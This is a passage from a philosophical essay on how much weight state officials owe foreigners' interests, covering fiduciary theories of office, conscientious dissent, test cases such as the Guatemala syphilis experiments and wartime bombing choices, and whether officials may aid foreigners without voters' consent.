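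The defence lawyer is also an odd model for an official. We usually allow her so much freedom because her client is a lone individual facing the power of the state. Luban holds other lawyers responsible for whether they serve justice, but makes an exception for criminal defence on such grounds. *Further Reflections on Libertarian Criminal Defense*, a reply from a critic who otherwise admires his work, rejects even this exception. The prosecutor, who is the state's own lawyer, has less freedom. The Federalist Society's *The Role of the Lawyer in the Criminal Justice System* quotes the US Supreme Court's view that a prosecutor's aim is not to win but "that justice shall be done". A minister who commands an army and a border force is more like a prosecutor than a defence lawyer.

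### What private law forbids trustees and directors

Private law does not excuse people who wrong outsiders for a client's benefit. In England and America, an agent who defrauds someone on her principal's behalf is personally liable to the victim, even if the principal told her to do it. A trust created for a criminal purpose is invalid. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, treat a director who knowingly makes her company break the law as disloyal to the company, even if the crime is profitable. So a trustee who burns down a rival's warehouse can't claim that loyalty to her beneficiaries required it.

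But trustees don't have to be kind to outsiders. A trustee may drive a hard bargain, raise the rent to the market rate, and evict a tenant who stops paying. An official who copied her would give foreigners a weight *w* of 0 but accept constraints against wronging them, which is close to the position Hunt thinks can survive Buchanan's criticism. However, the trustee works inside a state, where Parliament can limit rents or evictions and taxes may pay for the tenant's next home. No world government does this for a foreigner who loses out because of British policy, so indifference that is tolerable in a trustee may be much worse in an official.

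The rules of a job can also be bad. Applbaum examines the career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who worked for Louis XVI, beheaded him after the Revolution, and then beheaded members of each political faction as it lost power. By the standards of his trade, Sanson was excellent at his job. Applbaum concludes that the rules of a role do not necessarily have moral content, so an official who follows them perfectly may still act very wrongly.

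Public bodies in England have much the same duties as everyone else not to cause harm. *The Public Trust* (Endicott 2018) discusses a flood board that tried to mend a breach in a farmer's defences, but worked so badly that his land stayed under water for six months, when careful work would have dried it out within days. The House of Lords held in 1941 that the board had a duty not to make the flood worse, but no duty in negligence to get rid of it. Endicott thinks this was fair. A general duty to compensate people for failed help might make public bodies reluctant to help at all, but they should pay when their own carelessness causes harm. The farmer's claim not to have his land flooded doesn't depend on his being British, so a French visitor who owned the next field would have had the same claim.

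### Carrying out citizens' duties to help

If officials act for citizens, they may take on some of the citizens' duties as well as their permissions. Suppose each citizen has some duty to help people in extreme need. Collins and Lawford-Smith showed how people who can do little alone may meet such a duty by getting a group to act for them, and a state is the largest group most people belong to.

It seems a state may carry out this duty for its citizens. But a duty to help usually leaves people some choice about whom to help and how. A woman who already supports a hospital in Malawi might object if the state taxed her to feed people in Sudan. The state could partly meet the objection by counting what she has already given toward what she owes. Suppose a million taxpayers each owe £30, and 400,000 of them have already given that much to charity. The state needs to collect only the remaining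 £18 million, and can take it from the 600,000 who have given nothing.

A deeper objection is that the state shouldn't enforce every moral duty. We ought to be grateful to our teachers, but no government should fine us if we aren't. The duty to save people from starvation seems more like a duty to repay a debt than a duty to be grateful, because their lives depend on it. Many states already force their citizens, through taxes, to support strangers at home. Someone who accepts those taxes but objects in principle to enforcing a duty to people abroad needs to explain why the border matters, perhaps with one of the arguments from shared institutions.

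Whether a state must act depends partly on whether anyone else can. Endicott observes that navies have a duty to rescue shipwrecked people because every seafarer has one. Even if taxpayers bought a warship purely for their own defence, its captain must still rescue a foreign crew from a sinking fishing boat, because the taxpayers are at home and only she can reach it. Similarly, only governments can issue visas, cancel debts owed to the state, or allow military aircraft to carry food. Private citizens can give money without the government's help, so the case for requiring the state to give it is weaker. But this holds only as long as citizens do give, because nobody will feed the hungry if citizens and the government each leave famine relief to the other.

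Endicott says the public trust, the general duty of those who hold public power, can include fulfilling the community's moral duties. But he doesn't think needy people become beneficiaries of a trust whenever someone could help them. Their claim depends on how great their need is and on the community's resources, whereas the beneficiary of a private trust has a right to her money even if she is already rich.

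### Whether officials are fiduciaries

Legal scholars disagree about whether officials are fiduciaries for their citizens. Natelson (2001), in *The Government as Fiduciary*, points out that American law imposes no general fiduciary obligation on elected or senior appointed officials, who face only ethics laws, constitutional limits and similar rules. He thinks it should. He observes that private law usually imposes stricter duties on managers when people depend on them more. Officers of a service club, whose members can leave by writing a letter, have few duties, while trustees who control a child's inheritance have many. That principle would support Criddle and Fox-Decent's view that a state has fiduciary duties to the foreigners it detains.

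In *Fiduciary Political Theory*, Ethan Leib and Stephen Galoob doubt that the idea works everywhere. They argue that fiduciary norms require people to deliberate in certain ways, act for the right reasons, and keep looking for new information about their beneficiaries' interests. They think judges' duties fit this description but leave open whether administrators' duties do. To show that international law doesn't fit, they imagine that State A refuses to extradite people to State B solely to please B's enemy, State C. A's officials don't know that B tortures prisoners, but their policy still protects people from torture. Leib and Galoob conclude that A has respected human rights law, although a fiduciary with such motives would have breached her duty.

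In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) reply that private fiduciary law ignores motives too. A trustee who makes an unauthorised profit must give it up even if she acted in good faith, and one who serves her beneficiary well only because she fears a lawsuit has broken no rule. Criddle and Fox-Decent also argue that human rights law is concerned with more than outcomes. In a case against Sweden, the UN Committee Against Torture affirmed that a state may violate its duties by deporting someone into danger even if nobody tortures him, so officials must take the risk seriously before they act.

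This reply is convincing about motives, and it shows that officials can owe foreigners careful thought as well as a harmless result. But people can owe others careful thought without being their fiduciaries. A driver, for example, has to look out for pedestrians even though she isn't their trustee.

Endicott argues that public duties are too varied to be fiduciary in general. A police officer should oppose a would-be murderer, not loyally advance his interests. A jury owes the accused a fair hearing but should give no weight to how much he would like an acquittal. A museum curator does have fiduciary duties, but she owes them to the museum, not its visitors. Citizens also do not own public property the way beneficiaries own a trust. In England, the beneficiaries of a private trust can sometimes wind it up and share out the property, but "The citizens of France cannot wind up France". In Endicott's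 view, officials have an overarching duty to serve the public good by making the community a good one through just means. That duty forbids torturing or slaughtering people, whatever the gain.

If Endicott is right, an official can't excuse an injustice to foreigners by saying she owes citizens a trustee's undivided loyalty. She owes them a good community, and a community that slaughters outsiders isn't good. But his account doesn't determine how much foreigners' welfare should count. A just community might still spend nearly all its money on its own schools and bridges.

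Jackson's *Public and Private Fiduciaries* (2024) raises a problem about loyalty to citizens. A private trustee serves particular people whose interests she can identify, but an official serves a population that disagrees about its interests. Criddle and colleagues also admit that nobody can do what is best for each of several million people at once. Jackson fears that if we treat the people as a single client with clear instructions, judges and demagogues will supply them. She thinks company law is a better model, because directors also act for a large and changing group and have to face elections. Her warning applies to ministers who say that the nation wants them to ignore foreigners, since some citizens may want that while others give money to refugees. Even under company law, such ministers couldn't wrong outsiders, because directors may not do so for their shareholders.

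### When conscience and instructions conflict

An official who believes her government is about to wrong people abroad can advise against it, obey, refuse or resign. Some British civil servants say that their personal moral views should play no part in this choice. Applbaum compares them with the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who dismisses two Jewish maids because his employer tells him to. Applbaum thinks that public servants have to judge both whether a policy is just and whether the people ordering it have legitimate authority, and that these judgments will sometimes justify disobedience.

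An official should nearly always start by advising her minister. She can report what people across the border think of a proposed dam, and she can also say that it may be unlawful or that another site would cost only slightly more. Even an official who gives no weight to foreigners' interests should mention the risk of retaliation.

If the minister goes ahead, the official should usually carry out a policy she merely thinks mistaken or ungenerous, such as a modest cut in the aid budget. She may be wrong, and no government could work if every official followed her own theory of justice. This reasoning doesn't extend to an order to help deport someone to a country where he will probably face torture. By the transfer argument, the minister has no permission to do this and so can't give her any. Luban adds that people can always step back from a role and ask whether to continue in it, though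 leaving usually involves something morally bad, such as disloyalty or broken promises, even when it is clearly right.

Refusing an order and resigning both keep an official from taking part in a wrong, but they may have different effects. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was trying to obtain the Watergate tapes. Richardson resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and Robert Bork, who was next in line, dismissed Cox. Applbaum concludes, on assumptions he considers plausible, that obeying Nixon violated political liberties. He rejects the view that all of these men played their proper parts in a system of divided powers. In March 2003 Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned because she did not accept that invading Iraq would be lawful,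 and the invasion went ahead without her help.

Officials who stay in their jobs often say that someone else would do the work anyway. This may be true, but it doesn't justify much, since a hired killer could say it too. They would have a better reason to stay if a replacement would treat people more cruelly. A border officer who treats migrants decently might reasonably think so, but she should be suspicious of this belief because it lets her keep her salary.

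She might also stay and resist in secret. Applbaum distinguishes dissent that works by persuasion, by incentives and by deception. When an official refuses openly, her minister can argue with her, overrule her or find someone else. If she secretly hides a file, he can do none of these things, and nobody will correct her if she is wrong. So deception needs a much stronger justification than open refusal. An official who hid refugees from a government that meant to kill them would have such a justification, but one who deliberately lost the paperwork for a deportation because she found the visa rules a little too strict would not.

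## Test cases for and against discounting foreigners

Most people, whether or not they have a theory about what officials owe foreigners, would approve of an official who hid refugees from a government that meant to kill them. Philosophers use clear judgments like this to test theories. If a theory implies that an official may do something plainly wrong, its defenders have to show that the case leaves something out or that the judgment is mistaken. Critics of partiality and critics of impartiality both have cases that seem to count against the view they oppose.

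### A profitable war and a small gain for the rich

Suppose a powerful country could invade a weak and peaceful neighbour, take its mines, and end up richer. According to Christopher Parsons, Buchanan raises a case like this against the thesis that a state may always follow the national interest alone.

The war in this example benefits the invader. A realist can reply that such wars rarely do, because occupation is expensive and other states retaliate. That is often true, but if the invader's losses were the only objection, it would disappear once the invader found a way to win without them. The invader also cannot justify the war by fear, because the neighbour is too weak to threaten anyone.

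Giving foreigners some weight does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the invader has 100 million citizens, who would each gain 10 units of welfare, while each of the neighbour's million people would lose 500. The invaders gain 1,000 million and the victims lose 500 million, so the war raises total welfare even if foreigners count equally (*w* = 1). Most people would still condemn it. The case supports a constraint against aggressive war. It is as much a problem for an official who counts everyone equally and accepts no constraints as for one who counts only citizens.

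An official could accept that constraint and still give foreigners no weight in anything else. Buchanan's example of the very rich, well-protected country is meant to challenge this position. Its official can either make the country slightly richer or greatly improve the lives of the world's poorest people, and neither choice involves attacking anyone.

Her best reply is that the money belongs to her citizens, who can give it away themselves if they wish. But we can change the example to avoid public money. Suppose that relaxing an import rule would cost each citizen £1 a year in lost business and double the incomes of a million very poor farmers abroad. Keeping the rule would be hard to justify. Someone who thinks a state exists only to benefit its own citizens could still defend the rule, but would have to accept that no gain to the farmers, however large, could justify the loss of £1.

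The judgment that the official should help is compatible with a very low weight *w* on foreigners' welfare. If she could produce 1 unit of benefit at home or 1,000 abroad, she should choose the 1,000 whenever *w* is above 0.001. The judgment also weakens if the farmers are already comfortable, which fits Nagel's idea that we owe foreigners help up to a threshold at least as well as it fits a constant weight on their welfare.

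### An officer, a tourist and a slashed tyre

*National Partiality and the Rights of Foreigners*, a 2016 post by Freiman and Hidalgo on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes two women walking down a street. Robin is American and Sally is Canadian. George, an American who lives on the street, threatens to assault and kidnap them unless they turn back. His threat to Sally seems just as wrong as his threat to Robin, and the threat would be no better if he were a police officer.

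The example is a good objection to the view that American officials need to respect only Americans' liberty. Freiman and Hidalgo think it also counts against immigration restrictions, because these are coercive too. A defender of restrictions can answer that George has no right to close the street to anyone, but a state has a right to decide which foreigners may enter. The example doesn't show whether states have that right, but even if they do, a border guard may not beat Sally up.

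Freiman and Hidalgo also imagine a security agent at LaGuardia airport who forcibly stops a Greek tourist from buying the last cinnamon bun, to save it for a hungry New Yorker behind him. The agent is clearly in the wrong, although very little is at stake. But she would be just as wrong to stop one New Yorker to save the bun for another, so the wrong may lie in her use of force rather than in her favoring a fellow citizen. In *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, Davis (2021) suggests that she also acts wrongly because a country admitting visitors usually agrees to treat them like citizens during their stay. Neither explanation shows what the agent's government owes a Greek who is still in Athens.

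On Econlib, Caplan writes that he puts his children's welfare far ahead of strangers', but that if his child slashed a rival's tyres, he would hold the child responsible. He asks why people who restrain their favouritism towards their own children should not also restrain their much milder favouritism towards fellow citizens.

One reader replied that the real question is how much you would let your own child suffer to help a stranger. This is a fair question, but someone who would let her child suffer very little could still accept a ban on slashing foreigners' tyres.

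Parents also punish children partly for the children's own good, so it is unclear how much of the duty Caplan describes comes from what the child did to the rival. Freiman and Hidalgo adapt a better example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. Your daughter is one of two finalists for a job, and the other would accept lower pay, so you physically stop him from getting to his interview. Your love for her does not excuse this, and they argue that a government's duty to its workers does not excuse keeping out migrants who might lower wages. But you may refuse to drive the rival to his interview. Caplan sees closing a border as like blocking the rival's way, while Sailer sees it as more like refusing him a ride.

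### The experiments in Guatemala

Between 1946 and 1948, doctors from the US Public Health Service deliberately exposed people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid. *Ethically Impossible* (2011), the report of the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, counted 1,308 people exposed, mostly prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients, and found records of some treatment for 678. It also found several examples of deception and no evidence that the researchers had obtained consent.

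The researchers wanted better ways to prevent these diseases. During the war, a government adviser had predicted 350,000 new gonorrhoea infections among American servicemen, which would mean seven million lost days of service a year. An official who gave foreigners no weight and accepted no constraints would have had no moral objection to the experiments if they were useful and stayed secret.

The doctors knew that other people would object. In 1943 and 1944, some of them had exposed inmates of a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana, to gonorrhoea, but only inmates who volunteered. The planners of that study wrote a form explaining the risks and excluded psychiatric patients because they could not give voluntary consent. A colleague reported in a February 1947 letter that the Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, had said of the Guatemalan work, "you know, we couldn't do such an experiment in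 this country."

The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues considered several possible excuses. Military need was a weak excuse because the war was over. The Guatemalan authorities had cooperated, but they could not consent on behalf of the people the doctors infected. Standards of research ethics were still developing, but the Terre Haute experiments show that the doctors already understood the importance of consent.

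The inquiry also found that the researchers had designed the experiments badly, so a utilitarian could condemn the experiments for causing harm with little benefit. But most people would condemn them even if they had been well designed and had protected thousands of soldiers. Like the profitable war, this case supports a constraint that applies even when breaking it would produce a large total benefit.

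The Guatemala case is less useful for testing how much nationality matters. The commission thought it likely that the researchers chose Guatemala because it was out of the American public's sight and beyond the reach of American law. They may also have regarded its people as suitable subjects because of their poverty, race, remoteness or nationality. But citizenship did not protect people at home who were poor and had little power. From 1932 to 1972 the same health service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black American citizens in Alabama without treating them. John Cutler, who directed the Guatemala research, later worked on the Alabama study too.

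### A lawyer who argues for the other side

The blog post *Immigration* compares an official who serves the whole world to a lawyer who tells the judge that her opponent deserves to win, and to a football manager who orders his players to let in a few goals. Clients and fans would be furious, and the post applies the same principle to governments. The examples count against the view that an official should weigh everyone's interests equally in each decision, because the lawyer seems wrong to switch sides even if the other side deserves to win.

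Someone who counts everyone equally can reply that people are better off when lawyers argue for their clients, so an impartial official should also keep to her role where that has good results. The examples also come from contests, where opponents expect resistance. A lawyer who won't argue her opponent's case should still call an ambulance if he has a heart attack in court. The post also allows foreigners some claims, since it compares officials to the trustees of an estate that includes moral debts to former allies and to the peoples of former overseas territories.

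The same post has an example with numbers, which is more useful for comparing weights. Five people live in Richland and each has an income of 10, while everyone in Poorland has an income of 1. Richland can admit nobody or choose one of three policies:

| Policy | Immigrants admitted | Everyone's income in Richland | Total gain to the five citizens | Total gain to the immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
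| A | 1 | 15 | 25 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 10 | 55 |
| C | 20 | 9 | −5 | 160 |

If income is a rough measure of welfare, A produces the most weighted value when *w* is below about 0.21 and C does when *w* is higher, so B never comes first. Yet B is an appealing compromise, because it helps five immigrants and still leaves the citizens richer. Someone who prefers B can't simply be adding up weighted gains. She might give immigrants a weight above about 0.37, which is enough for B to beat A, and also hold that a government may not make its own citizens worse off.

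According to the post, the citizens should decide, and they may reject even A. This claim concerns who has the authority to choose, and it would not follow from any particular value of *w*.

### Rescue and the public budget

When war broke out between Israel and Hezbollah in 2006, the United States evacuated nearly 15,000 of its citizens from Lebanon. Few people think it should have offered the places by lottery to everyone in danger. An official who directly applied a weight of 1, counting foreigners' interests the same as citizens', would seem to have no reason to take Americans first.

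Goodin's theory gives an embassy official a reason to evacuate her own citizens first. Embassies keep in touch with their own citizens, so evacuations may go faster if each embassy starts with them. But this does not help a migrant worker whose government has sent no ship, or the Lebanese themselves. Suppose the embassy can give its last seat either to a citizen who has a safe flight the next morning or to a foreigner who will die without surgery that night. Most people would give it to the foreigner. So an embassy may start with its own citizens without putting every citizen's convenience ahead of every foreigner's life. Governments sometimes evacuate more foreigners than citizens. Most of the people American aircraft flew out of Kabul in August 2021 were Afghans.

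The case of a finance minister who sends most of her country's budget abroad is a stronger objection to giving foreigners equal weight. She closes schools and stops paying pensions because the money would save more lives elsewhere. A utilitarian can reply that her government would fall, the economy would suffer and the aid would soon stop. This is probably right, but many people would object to her policy even if none of those things happened.

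However, as with Sweden and Niger, the example counts almost as strongly against giving foreigners a moderate weight. If *w* is 0.5, the minister should keep sending money until it does only twice as much good abroad as at home, and by then she might have sent most of the budget. To avoid this result, a defender of moderate partiality needs something besides the weight, such as pensioners' right to what the state promised them or taxpayers' claim on their own taxes. But an official who gave foreigners a weight of 1 could respect the same promises and claims, so the example is poor evidence that *w* should be low.

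It also depends on the word "most". A minister who sent 2% abroad could still pay the pensions, and hardly anyone would call her policy absurd. It is much less clear where she should stop. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* suggests that a state may sometimes spend money on preserving its cultural heritage even when foreign aid would do more good, but calls this controversial.

### Killing foreign bystanders to save compatriots

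War makes the problem harder because a government may have to harm foreigners to protect citizens. Davis recounts an example from Hurka in which an attacker is about to kill a young woman, and her father can save her only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks the father may throw it, even if it would kill somewhat more than one bystander, because he is not aiming at them. By analogy, Hurka thinks a government may give its own civilians some preference over enemy civilians whom its attacks will kill as a side effect.

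Lefkowitz (2009), in *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, argues that we should instead imagine someone who throws the grenade to save a compatriot and kills one or more foreigners. He considers this unjustifiable. Miller defends national partiality but agrees about killing. He doesn't think it would be right to divert a runaway trolley from a compatriot towards a foreigner.

Many people think even the father may not throw the grenade. The Lieber Institute's *Collateral Damage and Innocent Bystanders in War* says that moral philosophers generally forbid knowingly killing an innocent bystander, even to save your own life. Yet the law of war permits some attacks that soldiers know will kill civilians. *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* concludes that this law is morally flawed because it allows soldiers to kill people who have done nothing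 to lose their right to life. If that is right, these killings are wrong whatever the victims' nationality. But this view would rule out many attacks in a war of self-defence, so most people who think such wars can be just must accept killing some bystanders.

An example from the philosopher Frances Kamm comes closer to testing a weight. A pilot fighting a just war can achieve the same military aim by bombing either of two targets. Bombing one will kill 100 of her own country's civilians, and bombing the other will kill 200 enemy civilians. Kamm thinks the pilot should choose the bombing that kills 200, which implies a *w* below 0.5 for enemy civilians. Lefkowitz points out that Free French pilots in the Second World War might have faced such a choice, between bombing a munitions factory in occupied France and bombing one in Germany.

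Kamm compares the state to someone who may turn a trolley away from herself even though it will then hit someone else. Lefkowitz objects that the state will survive the deaths of 100 citizens. This objection is weak, because the pilot may be acting for the citizens who would die. His best objection is that being permitted to save yourself does not mean you have to. A person who may turn the trolley away may also let it hit her, but Kamm says that the pilot ought to choose the bombing that kills more people.

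Kamm also thinks soldiers should give more weight to the lives of civilians in neutral countries than to the lives of their own civilians. In the formula, *w* would then be above 1 for neutrals and below 0.5 for enemy civilians. So even a defender of partiality may give different foreigners different weights, depending on their country's part in the war.

In *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, Lazar gives a different defence of killing in war, arguing that people have duties to protect their family and friends, that armed forces carry out these duties for them, and that the duties can override the rights of some of the people killed. If soldiers have only the permissions that citizens can give them, as the transfer argument claims, this defence depends on whether the father may throw the grenade. It also doesn't favour compatriots as such, because a soldier defending a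 city protects its foreign residents too, and enemy civilians' families have the same kind of duty to protect them.

### Partiality limited to certain goods and contexts

Davis thinks that Lefkowitz and Miller may be right about grenades and trolleys but wrong to draw conclusions from them about war. He argues that partiality is often scope-restricted, meaning it applies only to certain interests in certain contexts. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sarah Stroud. If the cellist in your quintet can't afford a new bow, you may have a reason to buy her one instead of giving the money to famine relief. But you have no such reason to help her with expenses unrelated to the quintet, whereas a parent's concern for a child has no comparable limit.

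On this view, compatriots are more like members of the quintet. Suppose a plane crashes on a remote island and you can share food with only some of the survivors, all of whom need it equally. Davis thinks you have no reason to choose the ones from your own country. But if your country's navy arrives and can't take everyone, he thinks the crew have a reason to rescue their compatriots first. He thinks a fishing crew from the same country would not have this reason and should choose by need. In his view, citizenship becomes relevant when people act through an institution that citizens share, such as the navy.

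Shared nationality can also matter because of other people's aims. If terrorists attack a resort because its guests come from a particular country, Davis thinks the guests have a special reason to help each other. He argues that war often involves both shared institutions, through which states fight, and aggressors who target people for their nationality. National partiality might therefore apply in war even if it never permits a private person to throw a grenade.

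This is a good answer to anyone who thinks partiality must apply everywhere or nowhere. But the contrast between the two crews doesn't show that citizenship matters in itself, because Goodin could explain it just as well by pointing out that the navy, unlike the fishermen, has the job of protecting those citizens. The limit on context also doesn't restrain officials very much, since they nearly always act through shared institutions. Limiting which interests count would restrain them more.

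Davis also discusses a difficult objection. Someone is about to remove a life-saving medical device from your compatriot Bob, and you can stop him only with a grenade that will also kill two foreign bystanders. If Bob owns the device privately, it seems wrong to throw the grenade. On Davis's theory, the answer might change if a national health service had supplied it. He accepts that this would make a significant moral difference, but adds that war changes the context much more. Shared institutions are a better reason to favour compatriots in a rescue than to kill foreigners for their sake, and it is hard to believe that the bystanders' right to life could depend on who paid for the device.

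As Davis says, his argument shows only that national partiality can apply in war. It doesn't show that such partiality is strong enough to justify killing anyone.

### What the cases can show

The profitable war and the Guatemalan experiments refute the view that foreigners may be given a weight of 0, with no constraints on how officials treat them. We can't infer from these cases how much aid to give, because someone can accept a ban on attacking or infecting foreigners and still think the state owes them no help.

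Cases about help can usually set only very loose limits on *w*. Buchanan's example of the rich country may show only that *w* is above some tiny figure such as 0.001. If an official may produce 1 unit of benefit at home instead of 2 abroad, the reason may be that *w* is 0.5 or less, or that she is keeping a promise to her citizens. Cases in between would help to fix the figure, but most people have no firm opinion about them.

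Most of the cases against discounting foreigners involve harming them, whereas the embassy and finance minister cases, which favor discounting, involve choosing whom to help. So someone can accept the usual judgment about nearly all these cases by combining strong constraints against harm with some preference for citizens when giving help. To find out which feature a judgment depends on, we have to change one feature at a time.

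Suppose first that everyone affected is a citizen. A government that attacked a peaceful region of its own country to seize its mines would be at least as wrong as one that attacked a neighbour, so our judgment of such a war does not depend on the victims being foreign. A finance minister who moved most of the budget from rich regions to poor ones would be controversial, but much less shocking than one who sent it abroad. The border matters in this case, although this may be because people in both regions pay taxes and vote.

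It also matters whether an official harms foreigners or only fails to help them. Most people would let an official spend money on a hospital at home even if the money could have saved more lives abroad, but they would not let him bomb a foreign hospital to get its medicine. The size of the stakes matters less for harming than for helping. Stealing the tourist's bun is wrong even though he hardly needs it, while the duty to give a foreigner the last seat depends on how urgently he needs it.

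People can also disagree about what a case refutes. The philosopher David Rodin imagines an invader who wants some of a country's territory and will hurt only people who resist. Rodin concludes that the country may not kill to stop him, because the political rights at stake are less important than lives. *Toward a Collectivist National Defense* finds this conclusion so implausible that it counts against the theory behind it. The article also argues that, without some partiality towards its own self-government, a country would have to give in to any invader who left its people no worse off. But a rule allowing every country to defend itself would also let this one resist, without giving any country's citizens extra weight.

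Surveys suggest that many people give weight to nationality. In an experiment reported in *Weighing Lives in War*, Americans who read about a fictional American operation in Afghanistan were significantly more willing to accept the accidental deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones. *Not Just a War Theory* found that most Americans would risk some of their own soldiers' lives to spare a larger number of foreign civilians, although they still strongly favoured the soldiers.

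But people's reactions also vary with things that nobody should count as a reason. *Whose lives matter?* (Hua and Jamieson 2022) found that people opposed a conflict more when they thought its casualties were of their own race. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* reports that news of civilian deaths increased Americans' support for involvement only when the victims came from allied countries. Someone who feels that an official may let a foreigner die to save a compatriot should therefore ask whether she would feel the same if the foreigner were Canadian.

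## Whether officials may help foreigners without the voters' consent

Someone who thinks foreigners matter exactly as much as citizens can still object when an official helps foreigners without asking the voters. The treasurer of a village cricket club might believe, probably rightly, that the club's £2,000 would do far more good if spent on malaria nets than on a new roller. He would still have no right to spend it on nets, because the members paid it in for cricket. This doesn't imply that children with malaria matter less than cricketers, since he would have no more right to give the money to the village school.

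People who criticise officials for helping foreigners often confuse the claim that foreigners' interests count for little with the claim that officials lack authority to act on those interests without being asked. The first claim implies that *w* is low in the formula, but the second can be true at any value of *w*, including 1.

Officials need authority mainly when they want to help foreigners. If citizens may not poison a neighbouring country's river, then by the transfer argument they can't authorise an official to do it, and she needs nobody's consent to refuse. She would need authority to send that country £1 billion, because citizens might have wanted the money for something else.

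### Goldsmith on what democracies can do

Critics often fault the United States for staying out of treaties such as the one that created the International Criminal Court, or for failing to stop atrocities such as those in Rwanda. In *Liberal Democracy and Cosmopolitan Duty* (2003), the American law professor Jack Goldsmith disputes the view that the United States has a duty to help even when doing so would leave its own people worse off overall. He argues that the institutions of a liberal democracy can't easily produce such help, and that this limits the duty to provide it. He doesn't object to critics who say that helping others would serve Americans' own interests.

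Goldsmith uses "strong cosmopolitan action" to mean joining treaties that a government can't justify by their benefits at home, and intervening against atrocities when that takes substantial money and lives. He doesn't claim that states never act for others. Voters' reluctance is one obstacle to strong cosmopolitan action, and he thinks constitutional rules and collective action problems are others. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always block one. The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators and have less than a tenth of the country's population.

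Goldsmith also notes that many philosophers came to see a duty to help the whole world as too demanding for individuals, so they assigned it to governments instead. Martha Nussbaum, for example, thinks human sympathy is too uneven to produce a just world, but that good institutions could produce adequate results "in the absence of even a single perfect human being". Goldsmith replies that we also have to be realistic about institutions. Most of these philosophers think liberal democracy is the best way to run a country, so they are reluctant to replace it with a system that might be more generous to foreigners.

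Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but the obstacles Goldsmith describes only make costly help unlikely. In 1780 the British Parliament was very unlikely to abolish the slave trade, but it still ought to have done so, and it did in 1807.

It also matters whose choices create the obstacle. Suppose a treaty would cost each American $10 a year and save many lives abroad, but 40 senators vote it down. The president can't ratify it alone, so she has no duty to. But each of the 40 could have voted for it, and if they should have, their own refusal doesn't excuse them. Nor does voters' opposition excuse the voters who would have thrown those senators out for supporting it. The president may still have smaller duties, such as making the case for the treaty in public.

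The comparison with individuals is weaker than it looks because, as Goodin pointed out, a government can spread the cost. People also vote for taxes they would not pay voluntarily, because they know everyone else will have to pay too. But Goldsmith is right that imperfect people elect the governments that are supposed to make up for their imperfections.

His definition leaves out much of what governments do for foreigners. In the year he published the essay, Congress authorised $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS and other diseases abroad, which required neither a treaty nor an army. He could reply that supporters of the programme also thought it served American interests, so it may not count as help that leaves Americans worse off overall.

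Goldsmith's argument is more persuasive as a warning against bypassing the obstacles. A president who expected Congress to refuse might send troops to stop a massacre without asking. She might save many lives, but she would also weaken the rules that restrain presidents with worse motives. Someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight should take that harm seriously, since foreigners have as much interest as Americans in stopping presidents from starting wars alone.

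### Humanitarian intervention and the purpose of the state

The voters' consent would matter even more if a state existed only for its members' benefit. Buchanan attacks this view, which he describes as treating the state as a "discretionary association for the mutual advantage of its members". Arvan (2009), in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy*, sets out the attack in steps, which come to this:

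1. If the state is an association of this kind, it must aim only to advance its own citizens' interests.
2. Humanitarian intervention, meaning military action to stop atrocities in another country, is sometimes a moral requirement.
3. A state that must intervene for this reason must sometimes aim to advance foreigners' interests.
4. So the state is not an association of this kind.

Buchanan considers two forms of the view. On the simpler form, a government must always do what is best for its citizens. On the democratic form, it must do what they have voted for, so it may intervene if they want it to. But on either form, it would be legitimate for every state always to refuse to intervene for foreigners' sake. In April 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the UN Security Council voted to cut the peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. On the democratic form, the governments that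 voted for this did nothing wrong if their own citizens wanted to stay out.

Arvan rejects step 1. He argues that Locke and Rawls, the two philosophers Buchanan has in mind, both include duties to outsiders in their theories. Locke thought that people form states to get settled laws, impartial judges and reliable enforcement, but that they already have a duty to preserve the rest of mankind and still have it after they form a state. He also thought that someone with no other means of survival has a right to "so much of another's plenty as will keep him from extreme want". Rawls required states to promote basic human rights everywhere. On both theories, the state pursues its members' advantage only after accepting duties to everyone.

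Arvan defends Locke and Rawls well but gives up the idea that Buchanan set out to refute, agreeing that a state can't both rest on universal human interests and serve only its own citizens. So an official who says her government exists only for its members can't appeal to Locke. She could still reject step 2, as someone impressed by Morgenthau's warnings about crusades might. Arvan calls that step hard to dispute and mentions that 140 countries have ratified the Genocide Convention. But a government can accept a duty to prevent genocide without agreeing that it must send an army.

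More usefully, Arvan distinguishes internal legitimacy, a state's ability to justify its power to its own members, from external legitimacy, its ability to justify that power to humanity in general. Citizens can demand more of their state than outsiders can. Americans may complain to their government that its tax system is unfair to the poor, but most people would say that this is none of Norway's business. On Buchanan's theory, a government is legitimate if it does a credible job of protecting the basic human rights of everyone under its power, by means that respect those rights. Arvan thinks this standard is adequate for external legitimacy but too weak for internal legitimacy. Buchanan could answer that a state may have the right to rule while treating its citizens unjustly, so his theory doesn't have to list everything they can demand.

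It helps to distinguish what officials can justify to their voters from what they can justify to everyone else, because the same conduct can meet one standard and fail the other. A minister who secretly diverts the school budget to famine relief may be doing something the rest of humanity welcomes, but she can't justify it to the parents who voted for the schools. If she does nothing during a genocide because the voters don't care, she may satisfy them but be unable to justify her inaction to the victims.

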